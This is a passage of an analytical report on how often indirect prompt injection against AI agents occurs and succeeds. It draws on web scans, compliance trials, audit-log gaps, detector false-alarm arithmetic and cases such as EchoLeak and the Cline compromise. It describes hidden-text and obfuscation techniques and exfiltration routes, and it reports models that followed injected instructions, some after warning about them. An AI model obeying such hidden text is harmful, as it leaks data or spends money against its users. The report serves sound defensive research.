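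Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but his evidence is the text on the pages, and he doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. He also takes the shared wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, which is possible, but people also copy jokes and deterrents from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they collected, but say their data do not show coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint findings and noted that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

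In July, a third security firm, Zscaler, found something closer to one. Its report *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that poses as documentation for a Python software library. The operator filled the site with keywords so that it would rank high in search results when a person or coding agent looked for help installing the library. Hidden text presents a $3 licence as the fix for an error message and links to a payment page. Zscaler traced the site to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. The account has ten repositories that link to similar sites. According to SC Media, those sites also seek small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

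Even in this case, nobody has shown that an agent paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the site requests, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier scams. Human visitors can also see the site's payment options, so a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent had made it.

The firms' lists can't be added together because they overlap. The $5,000 PayPal page appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and the running-shoe site in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. News coverage sometimes claims more than the firms found. In May, Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks being executed against production AI systems. The two companies had documented only hostile text on web pages. Some of it may have worked, but a search of web pages can't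 establish that.

Some evidence also suggests that criminals want better tools. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that the security firm Proofpoint has seen sellers on closed forums develop prompt injection tools and advertise subscriptions to them. The advertisements don't prove that anyone has bought the tools or used them successfully. If the tools spread, they may produce less predictable wording than the copied one-liners that now dominate the web. Searches for known phrases would then find a smaller share of attacks, and the published counts could fall while attacks increased.

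### Whether models follow what is already there

Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 distinct injections from real web pages and tested each on 13 models in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The model's task was always to summarise the page. The researchers checked every answer by hand to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction instead.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
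|---|---|---|
| Plain text without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that the markup helps the model by showing that a sentence is in a comment or has a font size of zero. Software that strips the markup turns the same sentence into ordinary text. On plain text, small models (up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) followed the injection in 8.0% of runs, while the other groups of models averaged between 2.4% and 3.4%.

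The errors occurred because source code and full responses were too long for some models to process. Khodayari and colleagues therefore warn against reading the low rates for these formats as evidence that models resisted the instructions. But leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4% for source code and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for full responses. This correction may be too small, because long inputs most affected small models, which were also the most likely to follow the instructions. Still, the errors seem to explain little of the difference between these formats and plain text.

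Stripping a page to plain text can also remove the injection, if it is in a header or a comment. If the sample of 100 included such cases, some of the plain-text runs contained no instruction to follow, and the compliance rate among the rest was higher than 3.9%. The sampling also counted each distinct text once, however often it appears on the web. An agent browsing at random would meet the most copied instructions far more often than the others, so 3.9% isn't its expected compliance rate, even if its model behaved exactly like the average of the 13 models.

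The two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed 5 injections in 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of those runs. But in six runs across the study, the model warned of the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The trials measure compliance in one simple task. They can't show how often compliance would lead to harm, because a model that only writes a summary can't pay anyone or delete anything. Zscaler tested whether an agent would act on the instructions by giving it a web browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, in a closed environment without real money. After visiting the fake library site, the agent paid when it ran on 4 of the 26 models tested: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

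The 15% (four in 26) is the share of models that one page could manipulate, so it is not directly comparable with Khodayari and colleagues' 3.9%, which is a share of runs over 100 different texts. The 15% is probably higher because the fake site presents the payment as part of the user's task. The agent is trying to get a library working, and the page offers a way to clear the error. By contrast, 99% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected are instructions to drop the task, which are easier to recognise as an intrusion.

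Zscaler's other test used a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that declares the copy authoritative. When the agent also had the official site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent had only the fake page. The same model can accept or reject the same hostile page depending on what else the agent has read, so a company can't apply one compliance rate to every session that opens the page.

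### What a search of the web leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on explicit, written injections. They searched for English phrases from known attacks, with systematic variations, and the white paragraph in the supplier's PDF could easily contain none of them. Many of the search phrases tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions, which helps explain why 99% of the confirmed injections do so. A defender who reads that figure as a description of all attacks would watch for the crudest ones.

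Attackers can also disguise known phrases. The page with the fake glasses advertisement used invisible characters between letters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, commands split across page elements, and encoded text that a script decodes after the page loads. Some of the text existed only as a picture. A search of stored source code would miss much of this, but an agent that opens the page in a browser might read it.

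A site can send hostile text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and show an innocent page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and most social media. Google has seen injections on social media but is leaving them for a separate study. An attacker can post there without building a website or improving its search ranking.

For most companies, the largest omission from a web archive is text that never appears on the public web. An office assistant reads email, shared documents, calendar invitations and support tickets, and the valve supplier can attach his PDF to a message. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney reports a laboratory test in which text hidden in an email took control of an unprotected summariser every time. The email used the same HTML tricks that people use on web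 pages. Even a perfect search of a web archive can't show how often such messages reach real companies.

### Why page prevalence is not exposure

Suppose the hypothetical manufacturer's assistants open three web pages in each of their million sessions a year. If they chose pages at random from Common Crawl, they would open about 24 pages containing injections a year, more than double the ten hostile texts assumed earlier. They would open a page containing an attempt to extract secrets less than once every forty years.

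But agents don't choose pages at random. The chance that an agent's next page contains hostile text is

$$p = \sum_i v_i h_i$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the agent's visits that go to page $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if that page contains hostile text and 0 if it doesn't. The figure of 8 per million is the value of $p$ only if every page receives the same share of visits. Scans estimate the $h_i$ and say nothing about the $v_i$.

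An agent that mostly reads large news sites and official documentation would probably meet fewer injections than the average suggests, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and a concentration among those ranked between 100,000 and a million. Sites about banking and air travel also had comparatively low rates. Job listings, shopping and web hosting sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites, which matters to companies that use agents for recruitment or purchasing. An agent comparing little-known valve makers, for example, would spend much of its time on small sites, some of whose owners have a direct interest in its conclusions.

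Attackers can raise $v_i$ deliberately, as the fake library site shows. Suppose 1% of an agent's page visits come from searches for help with unfamiliar software, and the attacker's page receives one in a thousand of those visits. That single page would then contribute

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 10 \text{ per million visits}$$

which is more than all the injections Khodayari and colleagues found would contribute if the agent browsed at random. Yet in a scan of 1.2 billion pages, it would add one page to 9,676.

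Exposure also varies between companies more than an average suggests. The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, so an assistant that checks one of those sites every morning could read the same instruction hundreds of times a year, while most companies might never encounter it. If the assistant follows the instruction, its company may have an incident every day until someone notices.

Replacing the assumption that agents browse at random would require comparing the pages that companies' agents open with a list of pages known to contain injections. No such comparison appears to be public. Security vendors that count injections in their customers' traffic don't need the assumption, because they start from what the agents received.

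## What company logs and security detectors record

Companies that run AI systems, and the vendors that protect them, can count hostile text where it arrives. They also hold the records that could show whether an assistant obeyed it. In the valve example, hidden text in a supplier's PDF hijacks the manufacturer's purchasing assistant. If the manufacturer rents that assistant from a software vendor, and the vendor pays a model provider to run the language model, then the manufacturer, the vendor and the model provider each hold part of the evidence.

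### Who holds the evidence

The PDF arrived by email, so the manufacturer has a copy for as long as it keeps its mail. When the buyer asks for a comparison, the vendor's software extracts the text of the three files and sends it to the model with his request. The model returns a ranking and tool calls, which are requests for the software to take actions such as sending an email. The software carries them out, the manufacturer's mail server logs an outgoing message, and the buyer sees a table of prices with a draft order underneath.

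| Record | Holder | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's PDF | Manufacturer | An ordinary quotation, unless someone extracts the hidden text |
| Full input to the model | Vendor and model provider, if they store it | The hidden paragraph among the prices |
| Tool calls | Vendor | Three files opened, one order drafted, one email sent |
| Outgoing mail | Manufacturer | A message from the buyer's account to a new address |
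| Buyer's screen | Vendor, if it saves the chat | A plausible ranking |

Nothing in the manufacturer's own records looks like a break-in. The login is genuine, whereas a thief with a stolen password might log in from an unusual country. The assistant uses the buyer's account, opens the files he asked it to open and sends an email, which is one of the tasks the company bought it for. A new recipient address wouldn't stand out either, because purchasing staff write to new addresses all the time.

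Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what an investigator would need to explain such a case. The first item is a complete log of what went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning. The investigator also needs the exact model version, its settings and a history of recent changes. For each tool, the investigator needs to know what it could reach, what the agent tried to do with it, and its state before and after. Developers and vendors hold most of this information and, as Ezell and colleagues point out, have little incentive to share all their findings.

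Researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, in 2025. The public advisories explain what the attack did, but not whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and details of how Microsoft's defences worked before and after the fix.

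Some of these records don't last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for zero retention, under which they normally stored nothing. A company might choose that option to protect confidential data, but it would then lose the only proof that the model received hostile text unless it or its vendor kept a copy. The two-year period wouldn't apply to the valve manufacturer's records, because nobody has detected anything. If a losing supplier complains after five months that someone leaked his prices, the provider's copy is probably gone.

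Injections are harder to trace in logs when an assistant carries notes from one session to the next. Microsoft found businesses hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" links, according to the *AI Security Report 2026* from Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company. One click stored a lasting note in the AI's memory to treat the business as a trusted source. If a buyer clicked such a link in January and the assistant recommended the business in August, the August log might contain the note but not the link it came from. A company that keeps its logs for 180 days would have deleted the January session by then.

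### What Copilot's audit log contains

A company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, can look up the assistant's activity in audit records. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record lists the user, the time, the application, and every file or email that Copilot accessed, including whether Copilot read, created or changed it. For each file or email, a true-or-false field indicates whether Microsoft's detector found an injection in it. A separate field covers jailbreaks, which are attempts by the user to get past the model's rules.

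The injection field is close to what a company needs to estimate $p_{\text{meet}}$, the chance that a session meets hostile text. The company could divide the number of interactions marked "true" by the total number of interactions. But "false" covers both clean files and hostile ones that the detector missed. The field also doesn't record whether Copilot followed the instruction.

Investigators have to read the conversation to find out whether an injection succeeded, but the audit record contains only identifiers for the messages. Microsoft published a playbook for investigators in June 2026, which TechInformed quotes as stating that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Microsoft notes that investigators can see the text through its other tools if they have the right permissions and policies. The playbook's workflow also requires licences for several Microsoft security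 products. In the post introducing the playbook, Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that the signals don't form a coherent account of events without further structure.

The playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a possible signal that needs confirming. It also suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users and automated workflows can reach that number too. A session like the valve buyer's would produce only a handful of events, far below the threshold.

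The manufacturer's assistant comes from a different vendor, so Microsoft's audit system would cover it only if the manufacturer turned on a pay-as-you-go option. Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days.

### Entries that were never written

A log can also be incomplete even if no one has deleted anything. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training firm Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened it, and found that a user could cause this by wording the request in a certain way. He discovered the fault by chance while testing a feature that Pistachio was developing, so he believes it also happened by accident at other companies. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it in August but told him it had no plans to notify customers.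 Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) also covered the fault and the fix.

An injection investigator needs the missing entry most, because it connects the assistant's behaviour to the file it had just read. Korman typed his request himself, and his post doesn't describe trying to trigger the fault with text hidden in a document. An attacker could probably have triggered it that way, since a model that follows hidden instructions could follow one about how to word its answer.

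Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a different gap, in Microsoft's product for building custom agents. For at least four weeks in August and September 2025, the product failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes and then extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor. Copilot records interactions only for logged-in users, so it wouldn't have recorded the visitor's interactions either. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but Datadog later found that the product was again failing to log two of the four changes some or all of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

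Customers can also lose records through their own settings. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from a security training organisation, describes five places where a company has to configure Microsoft 365 logging. If one subscription is missing, Copilot's audit activity disappears without warning. One standard table contains only about 40% of all audit activity by default, with no indication that the rest is missing. Because that 40% refers to activity of every kind, the table might contain most of the relevant Copilot records or none of them, so an analyst can't correct a count of injections by multiplying it by 2.5.

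### Agents that nobody registered

Security teams can't collect logs from an agent they don't know about. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports on a poll of security leaders by the software company ServiceNow. Only 53% said they had a full and accurate record of every agent in use, and 24% had found agents running that nobody had registered. 31% could monitor in real time what their agents were accessing.

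The 24% depends on how hard each team looked for unregistered agents, and a team that never looked would have none to report. The 53% is also uncertain, since a team can believe its list is complete only because it hasn't found the missing agents.

An employee can create this situation in a few minutes by connecting an outside AI service to a work account. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from Sophos, another security company, describes a breach that the web hosting firm Vercel disclosed in April. An employee had signed up for an AI productivity tool with a corporate Google account and granted all the requested permissions. Attackers who had compromised the tool's maker used that access to get into Vercel's systems. They didn't need prompt injection, but an injection aimed at such a tool would give an attacker the same access, and the tool's maker would hold most of the records.

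Unregistered agents can distort a company's measured incident rate even if its logs of every other agent are perfect. Suppose the invented manufacturer logs a million sessions a year and averages 0.25 incidents in them, while its staff run another 200,000 sessions through tools unknown to the security team. If weaker safeguards give those tools ten times the incident rate, they add 0.5 incidents a year. The company would then average 0.75 incidents a year, two-thirds of them in sessions it has no record of.

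### Did the hidden text cause the action?

Even with the full record, an investigator still has to show that the hidden paragraph changed what the assistant did. This is easy for the leaked quotations. The outside address appears only in the hidden paragraph and nowhere else in the model's input, so the assistant almost certainly chose it because of that paragraph.

The ranking is harder. A single rerun without the paragraph won't settle whether the supplier would have come first anyway, because models usually contain an element of chance and can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the supplier comes first in 70% of reruns with the paragraph and in 40% without it. If the paragraph never hurts his ranking, the probability that it caused this particular first place is

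$$\frac{0.70 - 0.40}{0.70} \approx 43\%$$

He would therefore more likely than not have won honestly, even though the attack clearly works. An investigator who records every such case as an incident will count too many, but requiring proof in each case would reduce the count to zero. Over a hundred similar cases, the best estimate is that the attack changed 43 rankings, but nobody could identify which ones.

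The investigator also needs many reruns. With 20 of each kind, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 29 points, so the investigator could barely tell it from zero. Ezell and colleagues add that a faithful reconstruction requires the original session's model version and settings. If the provider has since replaced the model, the reruns measure how a different model responds.

If the vendor kept the model's written reasoning, it may refer directly to the hidden instruction, which would be good evidence that the model complied. Ezell and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, so the absence of any reference would prove little.

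### Why most alerts are false

Since people can't read a million sessions, companies rely on automatic detectors. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the main limit on such systems is how often they raise false alarms. What matters to the person reading alerts is the probability that a given alert is real. If $p$ is the share of sessions that are hostile, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate, that probability is

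$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The following results are for other values of $f$, with ten hostile sessions in a million and 90% sensitivity, as in the earlier example.

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | about 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

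Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add one true alert, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.01% would remove 4,900 false ones. The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is to conclude that an alert is probably genuine because 99.5% of harmless sessions trigger no alert. In this example, the odds are more than 500 to 1 that an alert is false.

A vendor's error rate also needs a unit, such as per document or per session. If the 0.5% applies to each document and a typical session includes ten, the chance that a harmless session triggers at least one alert is $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 4.9%. The firm would then have false alerts in about 49,000 sessions instead of 5,000.

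Having staff review the alerts helps, but the count of attacks can still be far off. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% per session, the firm gets about 14 alerts a day, which one analyst could handle. Suppose the analyst recognises six of the nine real attacks the detector flagged and mistakes 1% of the false alarms for attacks. The firm would then record 56 "confirmed" attacks for the year, of which 50 never happened, and would miss four of the ten real ones.

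The firm also can't get a reliable count by subtracting the false alarms it expects. If it receives 5,009 alerts and assumes a false-positive rate of exactly 0.5%, it will correctly estimate about ten attacks. If it assumes 0.49%, it will estimate about 120, and if it assumes 0.51%, the estimate will fall below zero. Measuring the rate that precisely would require a huge sample of harmless sessions, and the rate would shift whenever staff started using the assistant for something new.

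Some kinds of work are especially prone to false alarms. Sophos notes that security teams handle incident reports and malware analyses full of the same language as real attacks. It describes the early false-positive rate of its own injection scanner as low. In the invented firm, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 110,000 sessions for half of the alerts to be real.

Large security companies find rare events by applying several filters in sequence. In one two-week period, Sophos reduced 11.8 trillion events from customers' systems to 81,573 serious alerts, or about one event in 145 million, and found a campaign of password-stealing malware among them. Such filters benefit from decades of data on confirmed intrusions, but no comparable record exists yet for prompt injection.

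### Alerts and incidents can move in opposite directions

Even a true alert may not correspond to an incident. If the detector blocks the nine hostile sessions it flags, only the tenth, which it misses, can cause harm. Under the earlier assumptions that the assistant complies with 5% of attempts and that half of those cases cause harm, the firm should expect 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 incidents a year, none of which would appear among its alerts.

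If attackers find new wording and the detector's sensitivity falls to 50%, the firm gets five true alerts instead of nine, and its expected incidents rise fivefold to 0.125. A manager probably wouldn't notice the four missing alerts among 5,000 false ones. If he could count only the blocked attacks, he would conclude that the threat had nearly halved.

The real increase could be larger, because an attacker who has practised against the detector has probably also practised against the model. Attempts that escape detection may therefore succeed more often than the 5% average.

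Many alert systems don't separate these outcomes. According to TechInformed, the jailbreak alerts in Microsoft's Azure AI services cover both attempts that the content filter blocked and attempts it only detected, some of which may have gone through. Another Azure alert fires when passwords or keys appear in a model's response. This comes closer to recording an incident because it detects a disclosure, but the cause could just as easily be a developer who asked the model to explain a configuration file. Under the playbook, investigators check whether anyone requested a list of access keys within an hour of the alert. Such a request could mean someone is using the leaked credentials, but it wouldn't identify the text that caused the leak.

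### What vendors count in their customers' traffic

A vendor that screens prompts for many companies can at least compare detection rates from month to month. In a July 2026 summary of its report, Check Point Research said that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while detection rates for short payloads stayed roughly level. Long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents and web pages, so the company infers that indirect injection is becoming more common.

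A rate of 1% would be very high. The invented firm would face 10,000 hostile sessions a year, a thousand times the number assumed so far. If nothing blocked the attacks, about 50 of those sessions would be hijacked even at 0.5%, the lowest success rate in the public competition.

It is unclear what the 1% is a percentage of. The chart in the full report shows a "median" detection rate, with separate lines for short and long payloads. This could mean that nearly 1% of all prompts were long and malicious, or that the detector flagged nearly 1% of the long prompts. If a tenth of a company's million prompts are long, the first reading gives about 10,000 detections and the second about 1,000. The chart also doesn't show whether the median is across customers, days or something else.

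The traffic comes from organisations that use Check Point's AI security products, and Check Point doesn't give the number of customers or prompts in the summary or the chart. A fivefold rise over two months could reflect more attacks, but it could also come from a few new customers with unusual traffic, an update to the detector or a round of security tests. Check Point sells such tests itself and doesn't state in the summary whether the figures exclude them.

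The inference from length is also weak because prompts have grown, which Check Point Research attributes to agents now feeding whole web pages and documents into them. If long prompts went from 5% to 25% of traffic while the detector kept flagging the same share of them, flagged long prompts would rise fivefold as a share of all prompts. That could still mean more exposure to hostile text, but false alarms would grow at the same pace. Long payloads also include elaborate jailbreaks that users paste in themselves, which are direct attacks.

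None of the figures shows whether an attack succeeded. Check Point's research summary suggests that indirect injection is becoming "more operationally relevant", while a Check Point blog post says more confidently that it has already gone from proof of concept to operational threat, and then presents the company's products for detecting it. The fivefold rise is a reason to look more closely at long inputs, but we can't calculate $p_{\text{meet}}$ from it, let alone an incident rate.

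Microsoft's finding about "Summarize with AI" links concerns a narrower practice and is easier to interpret. Check Point Research puts the total at 50 cases from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses trying to improve how AI systems recommend them. These figures count only the senders, so the number of people who clicked the links and the number of assistants that then gave skewed advice could be anywhere from almost none to many thousands.

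Google can observe both email, through Gmail, and the assistant that reads it, Gemini. In his April post on Workspace, Gavish lists where Google learns of new attacks: human testers, automated testing, a reward programme for outside researchers, and public disclosures. Google then generates variants of these attacks to train and test its defences. The post gives no count of attacks on customers, and the "real-world impact" it describes comes from simulated attacks. Google can use this catalogue to decide what to defend against, but not to estimate how often criminals use each technique, because it includes a technique whether criminals use it daily or only one researcher has tried it.

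An email provider could produce a more useful figure by publishing the number of messages its detector flagged, the number its assistant processed, and the detector's error rates on a hand-checked sample. Outsiders could then estimate how often the assistant receives hostile email. To estimate how often the assistant follows the instructions in those emails, the provider would have to examine what the assistant did after reading messages the detector let through.

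## Published cases, vulnerability records and incident databases

Outsiders can't read a company's logs, so most of what they know about real attacks comes from published cases. The collection by Wang, Alam and colleagues showed that most published prompt injections are researchers' demonstrations. Headlines tend to call both demonstrations and real thefts "attacks", so anyone counting incidents has to separate the two first.

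Some published cases are demonstrations in which researchers hijack a product they set up themselves. Others are flaws that vendors fixed before any known abuse. In others, hostile text turned up in real traffic or on live pages, but nobody has shown that a company's AI system followed it. The incident rate should include only confirmed successes against organisations that hadn't agreed to a test.

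### EchoLeak and the vendor's assurance

Much can remain unknown about a flaw even after the vendor has fixed it, as with EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was out by 11 June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*).

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email about an ordinary topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and includes instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about that topic, Copilot finds the email and follows the instructions, gathering sensitive material from the conversation and sending it to the attacker's server.

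Aim's email got past Microsoft's injection detector because the text seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. The attack also bypassed a filter for links and images, and a browser rule that limits where a page can send data. Willison had already seen simpler versions of this kind of theft in a dozen products.

In the subtitle of *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first real-world exploit of its type. It targeted a real product, but the attackers were researchers.

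It is harder to establish whether anyone else used the flaw. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft states that bad actors did not access sensitive user data. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that there is no evidence of malicious use, which is a weaker claim because it would also be true if nobody had looked for evidence.

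Microsoft was in a good position to look. An attack would have involved an incoming email, a Copilot answer that drew on it and a request to an outside server, and Microsoft typically hosts both the mailbox and Copilot. A search for that combination could support the statement, provided the logs went back far enough and the search recognised attacks worded differently from Aim's. If there were $N$ attacks and the search had a chance $v$ of finding each one, the chance of finding none would be about

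$$e^{-Nv}$$

If $N$ attacks occurred and a search catches each one independently with probability $v$, the chance that it finds none falls below 5% once $Nv$ exceeds 3. Finding none therefore rules out more than about $3/v$ attacks at 95% confidence. If the search catches 80% of attacks, there could still have been about four, and if it catches 5%, there could have been 60.

SecurityWeek's account of Microsoft's advisory mentions the fix on Microsoft's servers but no search for victims. Microsoft also told customers they didn't need to do anything, which gave them little reason to check their own records. The statement may well be right, since the attack required combining several tricks, but customers have to take it on trust.

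### The Cline compromise

The best-documented candidate for a successful real-world injection is the compromise of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. In December 2025, its developers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Rizwan (2026) concedes in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands where the agent ran.

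The agent couldn't publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that released a new version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could replace those files and, once the nightly release loaded them, steal the passwords for publishing Cline.

Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reported it privately on 1 January and got no answer from the developers (*Clinejection*, 2026). He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its passwords, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry from which programmers install software. On 17 February, someone used the surviving password to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours.

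It is not clear whether the attacker got that password through prompt injection. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have done so but doesn't say that one did. Khan found failed release runs from 31 January to 3 February that looked like the result of tampering. He called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in but wasn't certain. On 10 February, he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline passwords.

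The strongest evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity with the help of an AI tool and recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title contained an injection. The wording followed tests that Khan had run on a public copy of the project. About five minutes after filing the report, the sender closed it and changed the title to "user error".

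None of these accounts includes a log showing that the agent obeyed that report. But similar injections had worked every time Khan tried them on his copy, and the signs of tampering began three days after the report. Injection is by far the most likely explanation, though the case is better described as probable than confirmed.

Khan's copy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate in the public competition, at 0.5%. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so his result can't be compared with that rate. His injected text presented the harmful command as routine preparation for the task, then told the agent to carry on sorting. A company that had chosen the model for its competition score would have badly underestimated the risk of this setup.

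The dates matter for counting such cases. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure. The attacker used the password then, but Cline had already removed the agent, so the injection must have come earlier. If Bargury's date is right, the attacker waited 20 days before using the password. If the attacker had never published anything, the only sign of the theft might have been a few odd failures in a build log.

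The attacker may also have been a researcher. Bargury found that the same account had recently probed a test project that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters, and he considers the evidence consistent with a demonstration. If so, a count limited to criminals would leave the case out. It still meets the definition of an incident if the injection worked, because Cline hadn't agreed to a test and its users received software they hadn't asked for.

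Incident counts also depend on the unit chosen. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its title from a blog post that reported about 4,000 downloads. That figure is plausible, because the tool normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. But one machine can download a package several times, and automated build systems download packages too. The same event could count as one hijacked session, one compromised company or up to 4,000 affected machines.

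Cline's apparently sincere assurance to Khan was wrong, which is a reason for caution about vendors' assurances in general. On 11 February, the company told him that it had revoked every publishing password. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active ones, but the page didn't list the password that the attacker used six days later. Outsiders learned of the mistake only because someone exploited it.

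### What the other cases show

Most other well-known cases are demonstrations or flaws that have been fixed. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that the firm Miggo Security found in Google's assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about his schedule, Gemini gave a harmless answer but also wrote a summary of his private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company setups.

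Researchers have published more findings of this kind in the second half of 2026, but confirmed victims remain hard to find. In August, the security firm Varonis published a flaw in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, one click on a prepared link put the attacker's instructions into the victim's chat. Rovo's research agent could then collect company data and post it on the public web.

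This is a borderline case of indirect injection, because the instructions arrive in the user's input box. Since a single agent did all the work, the audit trail resembled ordinary research. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates another attack on Rovo, one that needs no click.

The table also includes two cases from earlier sections and an April 2026 finding by the firm Capsule Security, which the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) summarises.

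| Case | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rovo attack without a click | Demonstration | Company documents in the testers' own server logs (PromptArmor) |
| EchoLeak | Fixed flaw | Aim's working attack, Microsoft's advisory and its statement that nobody abused the flaw |
| Gemini calendar invitation | Fixed flaw | Miggo's working attack and Google's fix (The Hacker News) |
| RovoBlast | Fixed flaw | Varonis's working attack and Atlassian's fix (Infosecurity Magazine) |
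| Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce | Fixed flaws | Capsule's findings and both vendors' patches (OECD) |
| "Summarize with AI" links | Seen in real use | 50 cases from 31 companies, with no count of assistants affected |
| Fake software library site | Seen on the live web | Hostile page, with no confirmed payment by an agent |
| Cline | Probable success | Recovered injection, signs of tampering and an unauthorised release |

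The Cline incident became public under unusual conditions. The agent worked on an open website, an archive kept a copy of the deleted report, and a researcher was already watching the project for signs of abuse. None of these conditions applies when an injection arrives in a purchasing department's mailbox.

### Why vulnerability records undercount

A CVE identifier is a catalogue number for a publicly known software flaw. A flaw like EchoLeak gets one identifier, in this case CVE-2025-32711, no matter how many times attackers have used it. EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 describes how bad an attack could be, not how often attacks happen.

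Vulnerability records work best for software that customers install themselves, because customers can use them to see which versions to replace. EchoLeak's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database lists "Microsoft 365 Copilot" as the affected product, with a dash for the version number. Customers use whatever version Microsoft is currently running. A vendor that fixes a flaw on its own servers therefore has less practical reason to request an identifier, and some of these flaws may never get one.

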